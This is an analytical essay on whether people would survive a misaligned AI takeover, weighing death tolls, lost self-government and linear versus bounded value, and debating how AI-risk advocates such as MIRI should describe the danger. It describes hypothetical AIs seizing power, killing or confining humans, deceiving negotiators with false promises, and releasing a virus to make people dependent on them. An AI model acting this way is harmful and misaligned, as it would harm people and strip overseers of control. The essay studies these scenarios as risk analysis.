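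Christiano replied that AI training creates much less pressure towards spite than human evolution did, because an AI gains nothing from spite during training. He also doubted that misaligned AI accounts for most of the risk of futures full of suffering. The participant suggested that an AI might still learn spite by competing with other AIs, or from developers trying to teach it a sense of justice. Christiano's point makes spite seem unlikely, but if even one surviving population in ten suffered ten times as intensely as the others enjoyed life, the average survivor's life would be slightly worse than nothing.

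### Losing self-government

Suppose survivors do get the small utopia. They are healthy and rich, and the AI lets them do anything that doesn't threaten its power. Many people would still say that the AI has gravely wronged the survivors, because they no longer govern themselves and never agreed to give that up.

Republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy, holds that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Similarly, survivors of a takeover would keep whatever they had only with the permission of an AI they couldn't remove, sue or outvote. On this view, the AI would wrong them even if it never used its power against them.

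Self-government also protects people's welfare. If people had a life expectancy of 1,400 years under an AI's protection, a one in a thousand chance each year that the AI would stop protecting them and they would die would reduce it to about 580. People who govern themselves make mistakes too, but they can usually correct them.

One objection is that most people already have very little political power. A single vote almost never decides an election, and billions of people live under governments they can't remove. For someone under a brutal dictatorship, rule by a generous AI might be an improvement. But a dictatorship can fall, and people can emigrate or hope that their children will be free. A takeover would permanently end those hopes for everyone. Christiano calls allowing a takeover a "serious and irreversible decision by our society" and thinks it would probably be a mistake even if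 billions of people didn't die.

Another objection is that humans have no right to control the future for ever. Responding to *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano summarised a view he associates with the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Rich Sutton. On this view, we benefited because earlier generations let their values give way to new ones, and we shouldn't create a slave society in which AIs do what humans want for ever. This is a good objection to a claim to rule AIs or other galaxies, but self-government is a claim to run one's own affairs, which people could do on a single planet. An AI that took every other star and irrevocably left Earth to its inhabitants would respect most of that claim, though it would still have decided the future of everything else without asking them.

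How much self-government is worth compared with life is a matter of judgement. Christiano once said that "no control over the future, 50% you die" is about 70% as alarming as the same loss of control with a 90% chance of death. Let death count as a loss of 1 and survival without self-government as a loss of *g*. A takeover that kills a share *k* of people then costs each person, on average:

*k* + (1 − *k*)*g*

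Christiano's 70% fits this formula if *g* is about 0.3. His remark was offhand, so this only illustrates how even a moderate *g* changes the person-affecting calculation. The table again assumes a 10% chance of takeover, and gives the expected loss in millions of deaths or their equivalent.

| Loss from living without self-government (*g*) | If 90% die | If 25% die | Factor by which the stakes fall |
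|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 738 | 205 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 746 | 267 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 763 | 390 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 820 | 820 | 1.0 |

Few people would set *g* at 1, since most who lose their political freedom still want to live. But *g* could be far lower and a takeover with many survivors would still be a disaster for the people alive now.

### Being unsure which view is right

Someone who gives some credence to each of these views could weight the stakes under each view by the probability that the view is correct. This requires a common scale for comparing stakes across views, and the choice of scale can determine the answer.

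Suppose someone gives 50% credence to a view on which value is linear in resources and 50% to a bounded view on which survivors with a billionth of the endowment keep 90% of the value. If extinction is worth 0 and the best possible future is worth 1 on both views, survival is worth about 0.45 on average, so it preserves nearly half of what a takeover would otherwise destroy. Now suppose instead that the survivors' society is worth 1 on both views. The best future is then worth a billion on the linear view and about 1.1 on the bounded view, for an average of about 500 million, of which survivors keep 1. Even if the linear view had only a 1% chance of being right, the best future would be worth about 10 million on average, and survival would still preserve almost none of it.

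*Beyond Existential Risk* lists several such methods and finds no agreement on which is correct, or on whether such comparisons are meaningful. MacAskill and Assadi are wary of methods that favour the view on which the stakes are highest, because these bring back the fanaticism that bounded value was supposed to avoid. If a view on which the best futures are a thousand times better can outweigh a more probable one, then a view on which they are a hundred thousand times better can outweigh both, and so on.

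In a moral parliament, each view gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do instead of adding up the stakes. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it might form one caucus in such a parliament. Person-affecting delegates would want the benefits of superintelligence within their lifetimes, while linear delegates would accept a long delay to lower the chance of takeover. The two groups might agree to fund research on ageing and wait longer, because Bostrom finds that lower ordinary mortality makes a longer delay acceptable for people alive now too.

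## Should survival change which work comes first?

Greenblatt and Christiano both expect many people to survive a takeover, but doubt that this should change what people do very much. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt says that on typical worldviews, your actions probably shouldn't change much if you come to expect a takeover to kill 25% of people rather than 90%. Christiano says the probability that billions die is unacceptably high whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

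Christiano's remark shows that AI risk deserves serious effort. But other risks are unacceptable too, and someone with a limited budget has to rank them. If expected deaths fell from 90% to 25%, AI risk could still be far too high but drop below some other cause in priority. So whether Greenblatt is right depends on which options one is choosing between and what one counts as a loss.

### AI and engineered pandemics

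Suppose a funder can take one percentage point off the chance of either an engineered pandemic that kills everyone or an AI takeover. If the funder counts only deaths among the 8.2 billion people alive now, the pandemic work saves 82 million people in expectation. The takeover work saves 74 million if a takeover kills 90% of people, 41 million if it kills half and about 20 million if it kills a quarter. In the last case, the pandemic work saves four times as many people. That could change which one the funder chooses, although nobody knows the cost of reducing either risk by a percentage point to within a factor of four.

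If value is linear in resources, the death toll hardly matters to the funder's comparison, which depends mainly on who would use the stars. After a takeover, the AI would use them, and *a* is again the value of its use of a resource relative to good use. After a pandemic that killed everyone, the universe might stay empty, or aliens or a later species from Earth might settle it. If *e* is the expected value of these outcomes on the same scale, the pandemic loses 1 − *e* and the takeover loses about 1 − *a*, so the takeover is worse whenever *a* is smaller than *e*.

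Greenblatt ranked such outcomes in a comment on Tremlett's *Announcing* (2025), a post introducing an online debate about extinction. He considered human extinction that spared other primates better than the destruction of all life on Earth, and both better than a misaligned takeover. He thought aliens were about 50% likely to settle most of the space we could have reached, and that they would share our preferences substantially more than the AIs would. He ranked only a few outcomes as worse than a takeover, including a universe where Earth is wiped out and no aliens exist.

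He later cut the ranking because readers could easily misinterpret it. He hadn't explained the difference between preferring one outcome to another and deciding what someone may do to bring it about. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is worse than a deadly pandemic can still think it would be monstrous to release a virus to prevent a takeover.

The ranking does matter for pandemics, since a virus designed to kill humans might well leave many other primates alive. Greenblatt guessed that these primates would probably develop an intelligent civilisation in 10 to 100 million years. On Ord's figures, a delay that long would lose only 0.2% to 2% of the reachable galaxies. So if Greenblatt is right about the primates, how much such a pandemic would harm the far future depends mostly on how good their civilisation would be.

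The table compares four disasters, using Christiano's guess of 0.25 for *a* and an assumed 90% chance that the survivors of a pandemic that killed 99% of people would rebuild civilisation. An *e* of 0.25 would be right if, for example, aliens had a 50% chance of settling our part of the universe and would use it half as well as we would.

| Disaster | Deaths | Loss on linear value if *e* is 0 | Loss on linear value if *e* is 0.25 |
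|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that kills everyone | 8.2 billion | 1 | 0.75 |
| Pandemic that kills 99% | 8.1 billion | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Takeover that kills half | 4.1 billion | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Takeover that kills nobody | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Survivors make an enormous difference to the long-term future after a pandemic, because they or their descendants could still settle the stars, but almost none after an AI takeover, because the AI already controls the stars. Someone who values resources linearly should therefore consider a bloodless takeover 7.5 to 10 times as bad as a pandemic that kills 99% of people, while someone who counts only deaths should consider the takeover no loss.

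### Preventing a takeover or surviving one

A similar choice comes up within AI safety. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a takeover, which would kill half of humanity. One project would lower the chance of takeover by one percentage point, to 19%. Another would leave the chance of takeover as it is but raise each person's chance of surviving one by ten points, from 50% to 60%. The expected numbers of lives saved are:

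Prevention: 1% × 50% × 8.2 billion = 41 million

Survival: 20% × 10% × 8.2 billion = 164 million

The survival project saves four times as many people. A one-point cut in the chance of takeover saves as many lives as a 2.5-point rise in the chance of surviving one. If a takeover would kill 90% of people, the same cut saves as many lives as a 4.5-point rise, and if it would kill 25%, as many as a 1.25-point rise. So the more people one expects an AI to spare, the fewer lives prevention saves compared with a given improvement in people's chances of survival.

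With linear value, prevention wins overwhelmingly. If *a* is 0.25, a one-point cut in the chance of takeover adds 0.75% of the value of the best future. The survival project adds almost nothing, even if survivors would hold a billionth of the cosmic endowment:

20% × 10% × 10⁻⁹ × 0.75 = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹

Prevention is worth 500 million times as much. No realistic difference in how hard the two projects are could make up for that.

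Someone who cares only about people alive now might also choose prevention, depending on what they count besides deaths, as the table shows. The second row treats survival without self-government as 0.3 times as bad as death, the figure implied by Christiano's offhand remark. The next two rows use Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years for life expectancy under an aligned AI, and assume that humanity gets an aligned AI if there is no takeover.

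| What one counts | Takeover one point less likely | Survival ten points more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided | 41 million | 164 million |
| Deaths avoided, plus the loss of self-government | 53 million | 115 million |
| Years of life per person, if survivors live 40 more years | 13.8 | 0.8 |
| Years of life per person, if survivors also live 1,400 years | 7 | 28 |
| Share of the best future's value, if value is linear | 0.0075 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

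In the third row, prevention is the better choice even though the calculation leaves out future people and distant galaxies. Survivors of a takeover would each lose more than 1,300 years of life, so saving them from death recovers only a small part of what they would lose. The survival project is clearly better only for someone who counts deaths alone, or who expects survivors to live about as well as they would have under an aligned AI.

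### What would make a takeover less deadly?

The simplest proposal is to train a little kindness into AIs as a fallback. Developers would still aim for full alignment, but if they failed, the AI might care enough about existing people to keep them alive.

By Greenblatt's estimates, if training raised the chance of a small motive to spare people from 85% to 100%, the expected share killed would fall from about 51% to 42%, just short of the ten points in the example. Redwood Research thinks a large motive could also greatly reduce killing during the takeover. But developers who could reliably make an AI care that much about people could probably have prevented the takeover.

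*Honorable AI*, an essay on how to make AI less of a threat, considers a more ambitious kind of kindness: a deep respect for the autonomy of beings that already exist. An AI with this respect would let them continue their lives even if it could replace them with something it liked more. It would also have to protect people from other AIs. According to the essay, such an AI would probably be harder to make than one that keeps its promises, and would very likely leave humans only "a sliver of the universe".

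The author's main proposal is a deal with an AI that is about as intelligent as humans, could quickly become much more capable, and keeps its word even in extreme situations. Humans would find or build such an AI and ask it to promise to destroy every other attempt to build AGI for 1,000 years, while interfering with human life as little as possible. In return, it could take half the universe and leave the other half to humanity. If it agreed, humans would let it act in the world and improve itself.

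The AI wouldn't need to care about people before it made the promise. But a dishonest AI would make the same promise, so the plan depends on telling honest AIs from dishonest ones. The author guesses that learning to make an honourable AI might take a century of work, and would prefer that humanity ban AGI for a very long time.

Such a deal could protect people's lives and also leave humanity far more than a sliver. Let *h* be the chance that the AI is honourable, and *t* the chance of takeover if humans refuse the deal. If value is linear and a dishonest AI would take everything, the deal is worth making when:

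*h* / 2 > 1 − *t*

With an *h* of 80%, someone with linear value would need *t* to be above 60% to accept the deal. Even if the AI were certain to keep its word, they would need *t* to be above 50%, because they would be giving up half of everything. Someone who counts only deaths would accept the deal whenever *t* was above 20%, because to them it only replaces one chance of takeover with another. The essay does describe a desperate situation, in which the humans tell the AI that humanity is probably about to lose control of the world.

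More modest deals might also help, especially with impatient AIs. Redwood Research doesn't count AIs gaining power as a takeover if they get it by trading with humans and largely honor the deal, so a successful deal of this kind would prevent a takeover as well as save lives.

Reducing races between AIs would make it less likely that they ruin Earth to keep up with one another, or that one of them would gain from mass killing. Redwood Research notes that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts even if they didn't stop an AI from eventually taking over. Better defences against engineered viruses seem a good example, and would also help against human terrorists.

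By Greenblatt's figures, preventing all deaths from the takeover itself would lower the expected share of people killed to 34%. This would help more than giving every AI a small motive to spare people. So anyone trying to make takeovers less deadly should probably pay at least as much attention to how AIs might fight as to whether they are kind.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

Most of this work doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories for comparing efforts to improve the long-term future. MacAskill and Assadi divide the value of an action into two parts in *Beyond Existential Risk*. Let *P*₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone wastes the time or money they have, and *K*₀ the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. *P*₁ and *K*₁ are the same quantities if they take the action instead. The action's overall impact is:

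(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The first term is its existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better if there is no catastrophe.

MacAskill and Assadi use this to argue against a rule that Bostrom called Maxipok. According to Maxipok, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In their counterexample, terrorists have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and governments could form a strong world government to stop them. This would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and make society more authoritarian, so that the future would be 5% less valuable. If the future without a world government is worth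 100, the impact of forming one is:

(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4

Someone who followed Maxipok would form the world government anyway, because the rule ignores the second term.

Bostrom's defence is that likely futures may be either very good or very bad, with little in between. If so, an action can do much good only by making the very bad ones less likely. Futures might divide this way because any reasonably good civilisation might keep improving until it was close to ideal. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that it would, since an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or refuse to hear moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

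They also think different groups could divide up space and use it in very different ways. Suppose only groups with good values create anything worthwhile, and they control 10% of the resources. Raising their share to 11% would make the future a tenth better without preventing any catastrophe.

Such a change matters for the far future only if it lasts. MacAskill and Assadi think some institutions or values are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. An AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking that its goals hadn't changed. Star systems may also be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settles them first could keep them. MacAskill and Assadi therefore recommend work on questions such as the rights of digital minds and who may claim resources in space, alongside work on existential risk.

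Their formula has no place for making takeovers less deadly. A takeover that people survive is still an existential catastrophe, and the formula measures value relative to catastrophe, so it treats all catastrophes as worth 0. To include this work, we can let *Z*₀ and *Z*₁ be the value of the future after a catastrophe, without and with the action:

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)(*K*₀ − *Z*₀) + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀) + (1 − *P*₁)(*Z*₁ − *Z*₀)

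The third term is the value of making a catastrophe less bad. If takeover is the only catastrophe and *Z* is the share of people who survive it, the survival project raises *Z* from 0.5 to 0.6. With a 20% chance of takeover, the third term is 0.02, or 164 million people, as before.

The third term can also be large on linear value, but for a different reason. *Z* is then almost exactly *a*, the value of the AI's civilisation. If developers could raise *a* from 0.25 to 0.30 in the AIs that take over, that would add 20% × 0.05 = 0.01, which is more than the 0.0075 from cutting the chance of takeover by one point. So someone with linear value also has reason to want a fallback, but they would gain little from an AI's slight kindness to the people alive now. They would want the AI to fill its own share of the universe with good lives, and it may be even harder to give an AI that aim than to make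 it slightly kind.

### The 2025 debate week

The EA Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, held a debate on a similar choice from 17 to 23 March 2025. Participants rated, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, the claim that "on the margin", trying to prevent "our extinction" does more good than trying to improve the futures in which we survive. "On the margin" meant where the next talented person or funder would do the most good. "Our" meant Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include AIs.

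That definition made takeovers hard to classify. Tremlett, who organised the debate, said it would not count as extinction if conscious AIs killed all humans and went on to live good lives. Greenblatt asked about a takeover by AIs whose own goals are worth almost nothing, but which keep most humans alive and do a lot of good elsewhere as part of acausal trades. Tremlett replied that he wasn't sure whether to count a takeover as extinction or as a worse future.

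The problem came up again in the comments on Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), where participants explained their votes. William Kiely thought the definition completely changed the meaning of the statement, so he ignored it and agreed fairly strongly. Tremlett then considered counting a takeover as extinction if humans died out and the AI was not conscious or morally valuable. Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagreed about what is morally valuable would then disagree about what counts as extinction.

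Cotton-Barratt thought AI risk deserved the most attention, but he voted against prioritising extinction risk. He expected most AI catastrophes to leave some kind of intelligent life in existence, even when they killed every human, and he considered future war the main threat to intelligent life.

Many of those who favoured work on preventing extinction thought it was more tractable. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research said that improving good futures was probably more important but much harder. Tremlett was uneasy about shaping the future beyond making sure that there is one, because visions that he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him today. When another participant suggested changing what superintelligences value, Tremlett doubted that anyone could. He said that we don't understand present models well and that what a model writes may not reflect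 its goals. Developers who tried to make AI kind as a fallback would likewise struggle to tell whether they had succeeded.

On the other side, one participant argued that nearly everyone has reason to worry about extinction, while few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future once AGI is common. Others expected the future to contain more suffering than happiness, especially if people treat digital minds as they now treat livestock. They saw little point in making such a future more likely.

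The organisers' round-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as an image, without a written tally. Readers could learn little about takeovers even from an exact count, because Kiely and Cotton-Barratt place takeovers on opposite sides of the question.

Several people thought the choice was artificial. jackva, a forum user, objected that few projects predictably do one of these things and not the other. A commenter on the announcement compared AI takeover to a serious car crash, which might kill you or leave you with a much worse life, so preventing the crash avoids both. The best reason to accept Greenblatt's claim about action is that preventing a takeover saves lives and also keeps the future in human hands, so people who disagree about which matters more can still support the same work. They need to settle the disagreement only when a project would do one without the other.

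### Does survival justify building AI faster?

If a takeover would probably spare most people, there is a serious case that humanity can accept more risk to get the benefits of AI sooner. Neither Greenblatt nor Christiano draws this conclusion.

The case is strongest for someone who cares only about deaths among people alive now. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that an aligned superintelligence would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then be worthwhile only if it saved more than 60 million people by making a takeover less likely. The table shows how far the chance of takeover would have to fall.

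| Share of people a takeover would kill | Fall in the chance of takeover needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 percentage points |
| 50% | 1.5 percentage points |
| 25% | 2.9 percentage points |

Suppose the chance of takeover is 20% and a year of safety research would lower it to 19%. For this person, the delay is worthwhile if a takeover would kill 90% of people, but not if it would kill half or a quarter. The change that Greenblatt considers unimportant would therefore reverse their decision.

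The conclusion depends on counting only deaths. If living without self-government is 0.3 times as bad as dying, the reduction needed in the last row shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.5. With linear value, a year's delay loses so little that almost any reduction in the chance of takeover makes up for it, whether or not people would survive. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives another reason to wait, which would apply even without any danger of extinction. International agreements or limits on computing power could postpone AGI and give humanity more time to deliberate before making irreversible decisions.

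Building AI faster could also make a takeover deadlier. If several developers rushed to finish first, they might release several misaligned AIs that fought one another or tried to seize power while people could still stop them. Greenblatt's estimate that half of humanity would die is an average over many kinds of takeover, and a takeover that followed a race could easily be worse than average. If haste raised the share of people killed in a takeover from 25% to 50% and the chance of takeover stayed at 20%, expected deaths would rise by 410 million, nearly seven times the number from a year's delay.

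## Should advocates still say that everyone would die?

Someone who values resources linearly thinks a takeover would be a disaster whether or not people survived it. Most people probably don't see it that way. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that people usually just don't want a rogue superintelligence to kill them, their families or their friends.

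Longtermists can justify their concern about AI risk without predicting mass death, but public support for reducing the risk may depend on that prediction. If the prediction is wrong, some supporters would have reason to care less, and the people who made it would lose credibility. Longtermists also have a motive to accept it too easily, because it persuades people who don't share their values.

### The accusation of misleading people

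In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares gave his reasons for thinking that an AI wholly indifferent to humans would kill them. The comments soon turned to what he and Yudkowsky were telling the public. Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and many people thought Soares was saying the same. One commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their loved ones live than about who controls the universe's resources.

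The commenter said that if the claim was false and the speaker knew it, it would be "deceptive rhetoric" that could frighten people who care less about distant galaxies into worrying more about AI. He compared it to climate activists claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill every human. He also worried that, even without lying, people tend to check a claim less carefully when it helps their cause than when it hurts it. This was a fair worry, since Soares had just said he hadn't thought much about what might happen to survivors.

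Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He had given the question limited thought, but every plausible future he saw for humanity after such a takeover involved something he would call death, such as a fire that consumes you and everyone you love. Aliens might later restore people, or someone might rescue them in a simulation, but he didn't think a warning had to mention this. Most people say they believe in an afterlife, and they still warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding that death may not be the end.

 

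He accepted that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he expected people to live on in the Solar System with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. He also doubted that most people would, on reflection, care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones. Even if he is right about that, it wouldn't excuse a false prediction, because listeners act on their current values.

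The commenter replied that his remaining objections were about the facts, which seems right. Soares was saying what he believed, so he wasn't deceiving anyone, but the belief still needed a defence. Soares acknowledged that his post didn't offer one, because it assumed an indifferent AI and left the case for expecting indifference to other writings. He added a sentence at the top to make this clearer.

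In a later exchange with Christiano, Soares was "somewhat persuaded" that it could be misleading not to mention that an AI might store people's brains and that someone might run them later. He considered adding footnotes about this, though most people he met doubted that an upload would be them. Yudkowsky said he sometimes mentions that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. Christiano thought such caveats covered only an AI with the weakest kindness and left out the possibility that a slightly kinder one could let people live in their own bodies.

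### Why MIRI chose a blunt message

MIRI made the claim that everyone would die central to its public work. In its 2024 communications strategy, it said it wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. It expected ordinary political bargaining to weaken any law, and thought policymakers would act strongly enough only if they understood that "building misaligned smarter-than-human systems will kill everyone, including their children".

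Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. It refused, partly because it believed many people at other organisations agreed with it in private but said something milder in public. It also thought that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message would persuade governments to take such drastic action. It planned a short book for general readers, with an online reference for details that wouldn't fit.

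Greenblatt did not object to saying that misaligned AI "will kill literally everyone" if the speaker thought this more than 75% likely. He would accept the statement even if the AI kept scans of some people and sold them to aliens, though he thought advocates should mention that possibility in places. But he doubted that Soares and Yudkowsky were that confident, partly because of his conversations with Soares.

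Greenblatt also thought MIRI had made the claim a core message because it was so easy to put into words, and had then argued for it without properly answering the best objections, such as the possibility that distant civilisations would reward an AI for sparing people. When critics raised these objections, MIRI's leaders said they hadn't thought much about the subject because they cared mostly about the long-term future. Greenblatt thought that, for most people, the case for preventing a takeover was equally good whether or not everyone would die, and he wanted MIRI to base its message on a more solid claim.

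A colleague of Soares's at MIRI answered that he wouldn't say AI was going to kill everyone if he thought humanity had even a 10% chance of getting a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo. He thought the chance was far lower. But he agreed that there was "something weird" about arguing mainly from extinction while caring more about the cosmic endowment, and he worried that this could lead to deception later. If MIRI came to expect that people would live but the endowment would go to waste, he would want it to change its message, even if the new one was less striking.

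He also said that he found the thought of his family and friends all dying unbearable, although as a philosopher he considered the loss of the long-term future worse. So it would be unfair to treat MIRI's talk of death as a mere tactic. But Greenblatt also criticized MIRI's leaders for not making a good enough case for the prediction, and that criticism applies whether or not they are sincere.

### Does near-certain death make a better case?

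Christiano thinks advocates would lose little if they stopped claiming that everyone would almost certainly die. He says they can easily argue that a takeover would be frightening, that it might well kill billions of people, and that handing over control of the universe is a serious decision even if nobody dies. In his view, claiming a 100% probability of death instead of 50% adds little to this case and draws advocates into arguments in which they look unreasonable.

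One participant found this puzzling, because a 95% chance of death ought to be almost twice as alarming as a 50% chance. Christiano replied with his offhand estimate that a 50% chance of death is 70% as alarming as a 90% chance. Even if it were only half as alarming, he thought the difference would matter less than whether people believed a takeover could happen at all.

We can use his figure to see how much credibility a weaker claim would have to gain. Suppose total concern is the share of listeners who take a warning seriously, multiplied by how alarming they find it. If 30% of listeners take the 90% claim seriously, the 50% claim produces more concern when the share who take it seriously is above:

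30% / 0.7 ≈ 43%

If alarm were proportional to the chance of death, the share would have to be above 54%. So the weaker claim has to be noticeably more believable than the stronger one to cause as much alarm, and Christiano's argument depends on how many people the stronger claim puts off.

Other participants thought the weaker claim might motivate people more. One suggested that people who hear "90%" may feel their fate is settled, whereas at 50% they can see a chance to improve it. Another said he would take much the same precautions if his house had a 30% chance of flooding this week as if it had an 80% chance. These were guesses based on their own reactions. In the small forum polls described earlier, most respondents didn't count disempowerment without mass death as "doom", which suggests that death matters a lot in how some people judge a takeover. But the respondents were volunteers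 choosing what a word should mean, so the result is weak evidence of what would move the public.

How alarmed people need to be also depends on what advocates ask for. A commenter on MIRI's strategy put the chance of doom this century below 20% and expected AI to be very good for people alive now. He said this made him much more hesitant to "shut everything down". His estimate allows for the chance that no takeover happens, so it doesn't show how he would react to learning that people might survive one. Still, his hesitation illustrates why the size of the risk can matter more to a campaign for a worldwide halt than to an appeal for research funding. Far more people would support research into a 5% risk of death than would give up a valuable technology to avoid it.

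Overstatement can also mislead people about what experts think. One reader of Soares's post had thought that people who worry about misaligned AI considered the death of every human by far the most likely outcome. The amount of disagreement in the comments surprised him, and he no longer knew what people meant by "P(doom)".

### Could talk of survival make people complacent?

The participant who questioned Christiano's figures also worried that talk of slight kindness would make a takeover sound like a 50% chance of a small utopia. That could sound better to many people than stopping AI development indefinitely.

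One participant suggested that "misaligned AI kills everyone because it doesn't care" might be a reasonable "lie-to-children", a simplification that leaves people about as worried as they should be. The full story involves simulations, trade with distant civilisations and futures full of suffering, and he thought it was too complicated for most audiences. Christiano replied that he objected to the simplified message because it was wrong, not because it was too alarming. He also doubted that anyone should tell such lies to adults. The participant then said he regretted the phrase. He said he had used it to explain why he felt less need to correct the message, and hadn't meant to recommend lying.

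His worry is still a good one, because a listener who hears "people survive" may picture ordinary life going on. But advocates can address this without claiming that everyone would die, by saying what survival might involve, such as living under an AI's permanent control or being one of the few people left after a war. Greenblatt did this in a comment under Soares's post. He thought an AI might well spare many people, but added that it would be "totally insane" to depend on this or to think it made the situation acceptable, and that a bloody conflict between AIs and humanity was reasonably likely.

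Another participant pointed out that slight kindness in an AI and human survival don't correspond very closely, and Christiano agreed. Some AIs might spare people as part of a bargain, and others might be slightly kind but have stronger preferences that conflict with human survival. An estimate that half of humanity would live therefore doesn't mean there is a 50% chance of a small utopia.

### The 2025 book

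Yudkowsky and Soares put the claim in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is sometimes more careful when speaking. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, he said that if AIs "don't care about you at all" and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". He made the same conditional claim in his 2023 post, and Christiano and Greenblatt accept something very close to it.

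The book covers some of the best-known hopes of survival. According to *Resources for Chapter 5*, the supplement's introduction to that part of the book, these include the ideas that AIs would leave us alone because the universe is big and that they would keep us as trading partners. The supplement then covers a longer list of what Yudkowsky and Soares call "hopes and copes". Its main arguments are that humans are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

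In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question of whether AIs might care at least a little with "Not in the way that matters." They warn against assuming that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice and will give humanity a respectable share of its resources. They also imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a preference for novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever. They don't expect this to happen, but use it to show that an AI could share nearly all our values and still ruin the future.

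People in that example would presumably be alive. Much of the supplement's answer has the same problem, because it supports the claim that people wouldn't flourish rather than the title's claim that they would die. Yudkowsky and Soares separate the two claims more clearly in a footnote. They say that confining humanity to a "terrarium" would waste a universe that people could have filled with love and laughter, then set this aside and argue that even a terrarium of happy humans is a narrow and unlikely outcome. So they do hold the stronger view, but a reader who accepts only that AIs would probably care about people in the wrong way has less reason to expect universal death than to expect a bad future.

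In the supplement's answer about non-human values, Yudkowsky and Soares also reply to the suspicion that they use fear of death to win support for a cause most people don't share. They say that they care about both people alive now and the long-term future, and that the two don't really conflict, because backing off from superintelligence is best for both. This is a good reply if building superintelligence now would almost certainly kill everyone. It is weaker if many people would survive, since a long delay would leave most people alive today to die of old age, and someone who cares only about them might accept the risk of building it now.

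A few listeners are unmoved by the prospect of human extinction. The supplement quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who imagined AIs killing us all and asked, "is it so bad?" Yudkowsky and Soares answer that killing everyone in the way of a grand vision is how a supervillain behaves, and that the galaxies an AI reshaped would probably contain no flourishing minds anyway. Advocates need the argument about the value of the future to convince someone like Sutton, but they could leave it out with most other people.

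### How reviewers responded

Some reviewers focused on whether AI could kill everyone. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler describes the book's comparison of controlling a superintelligence with a very difficult space mission. A space agency that fails to land its craft can pay to try again, but Adler explains that, according to the book, failing to control a superintelligence "could mean the death of every single person on Earth", which is a more cautious claim than the book's title.

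*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the magazine The Argument, discusses a story from the book in which an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for a cure. The reviewer had never found it implausible that a superintelligence could overpower humanity, and recommends the book to readers who do. But an AI that could kill everyone might still have reasons not to. In this part of the story, the AI gains power because sick people need its help, so it needs at least some of them to stay alive.

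In notes published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt calls it implausible that a takeover would be overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, and says the replies he has heard to the arguments for survival are not very compelling. He began the notes to explain why he expected more deaths than someone else did, but he also presented them as relevant to the debate about the book.

### What advocates could say instead

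People who have examined the arguments for survival and still think extinction is very likely can honestly say that everyone would die. Those who give extinction a 25% chance, as Greenblatt does, can't honestly say this, but they can say that a takeover could kill everyone, might well kill billions, and would by definition leave any survivors without control of humanity's future.

Advocates who disagree about the death toll could make all three claims together. Their message would also need less revision as estimates change. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt first put the chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people at 50%, and later cut it to about 20%. A campaign about losing control could have kept the same message after that change, whereas one that had used his first figure to claim near-certain death would already have been exaggerating and would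 then have had to retract its main claim.

Soares tries to persuade newcomers of less than the book's title suggests. He told Christiano that in a half-hour talk, he usually tries to convince people of a more than 5% chance of existential catastrophe within 20 years. He doesn't hide that his own estimate is much higher, but he doesn't expect people to leave agreeing with it.
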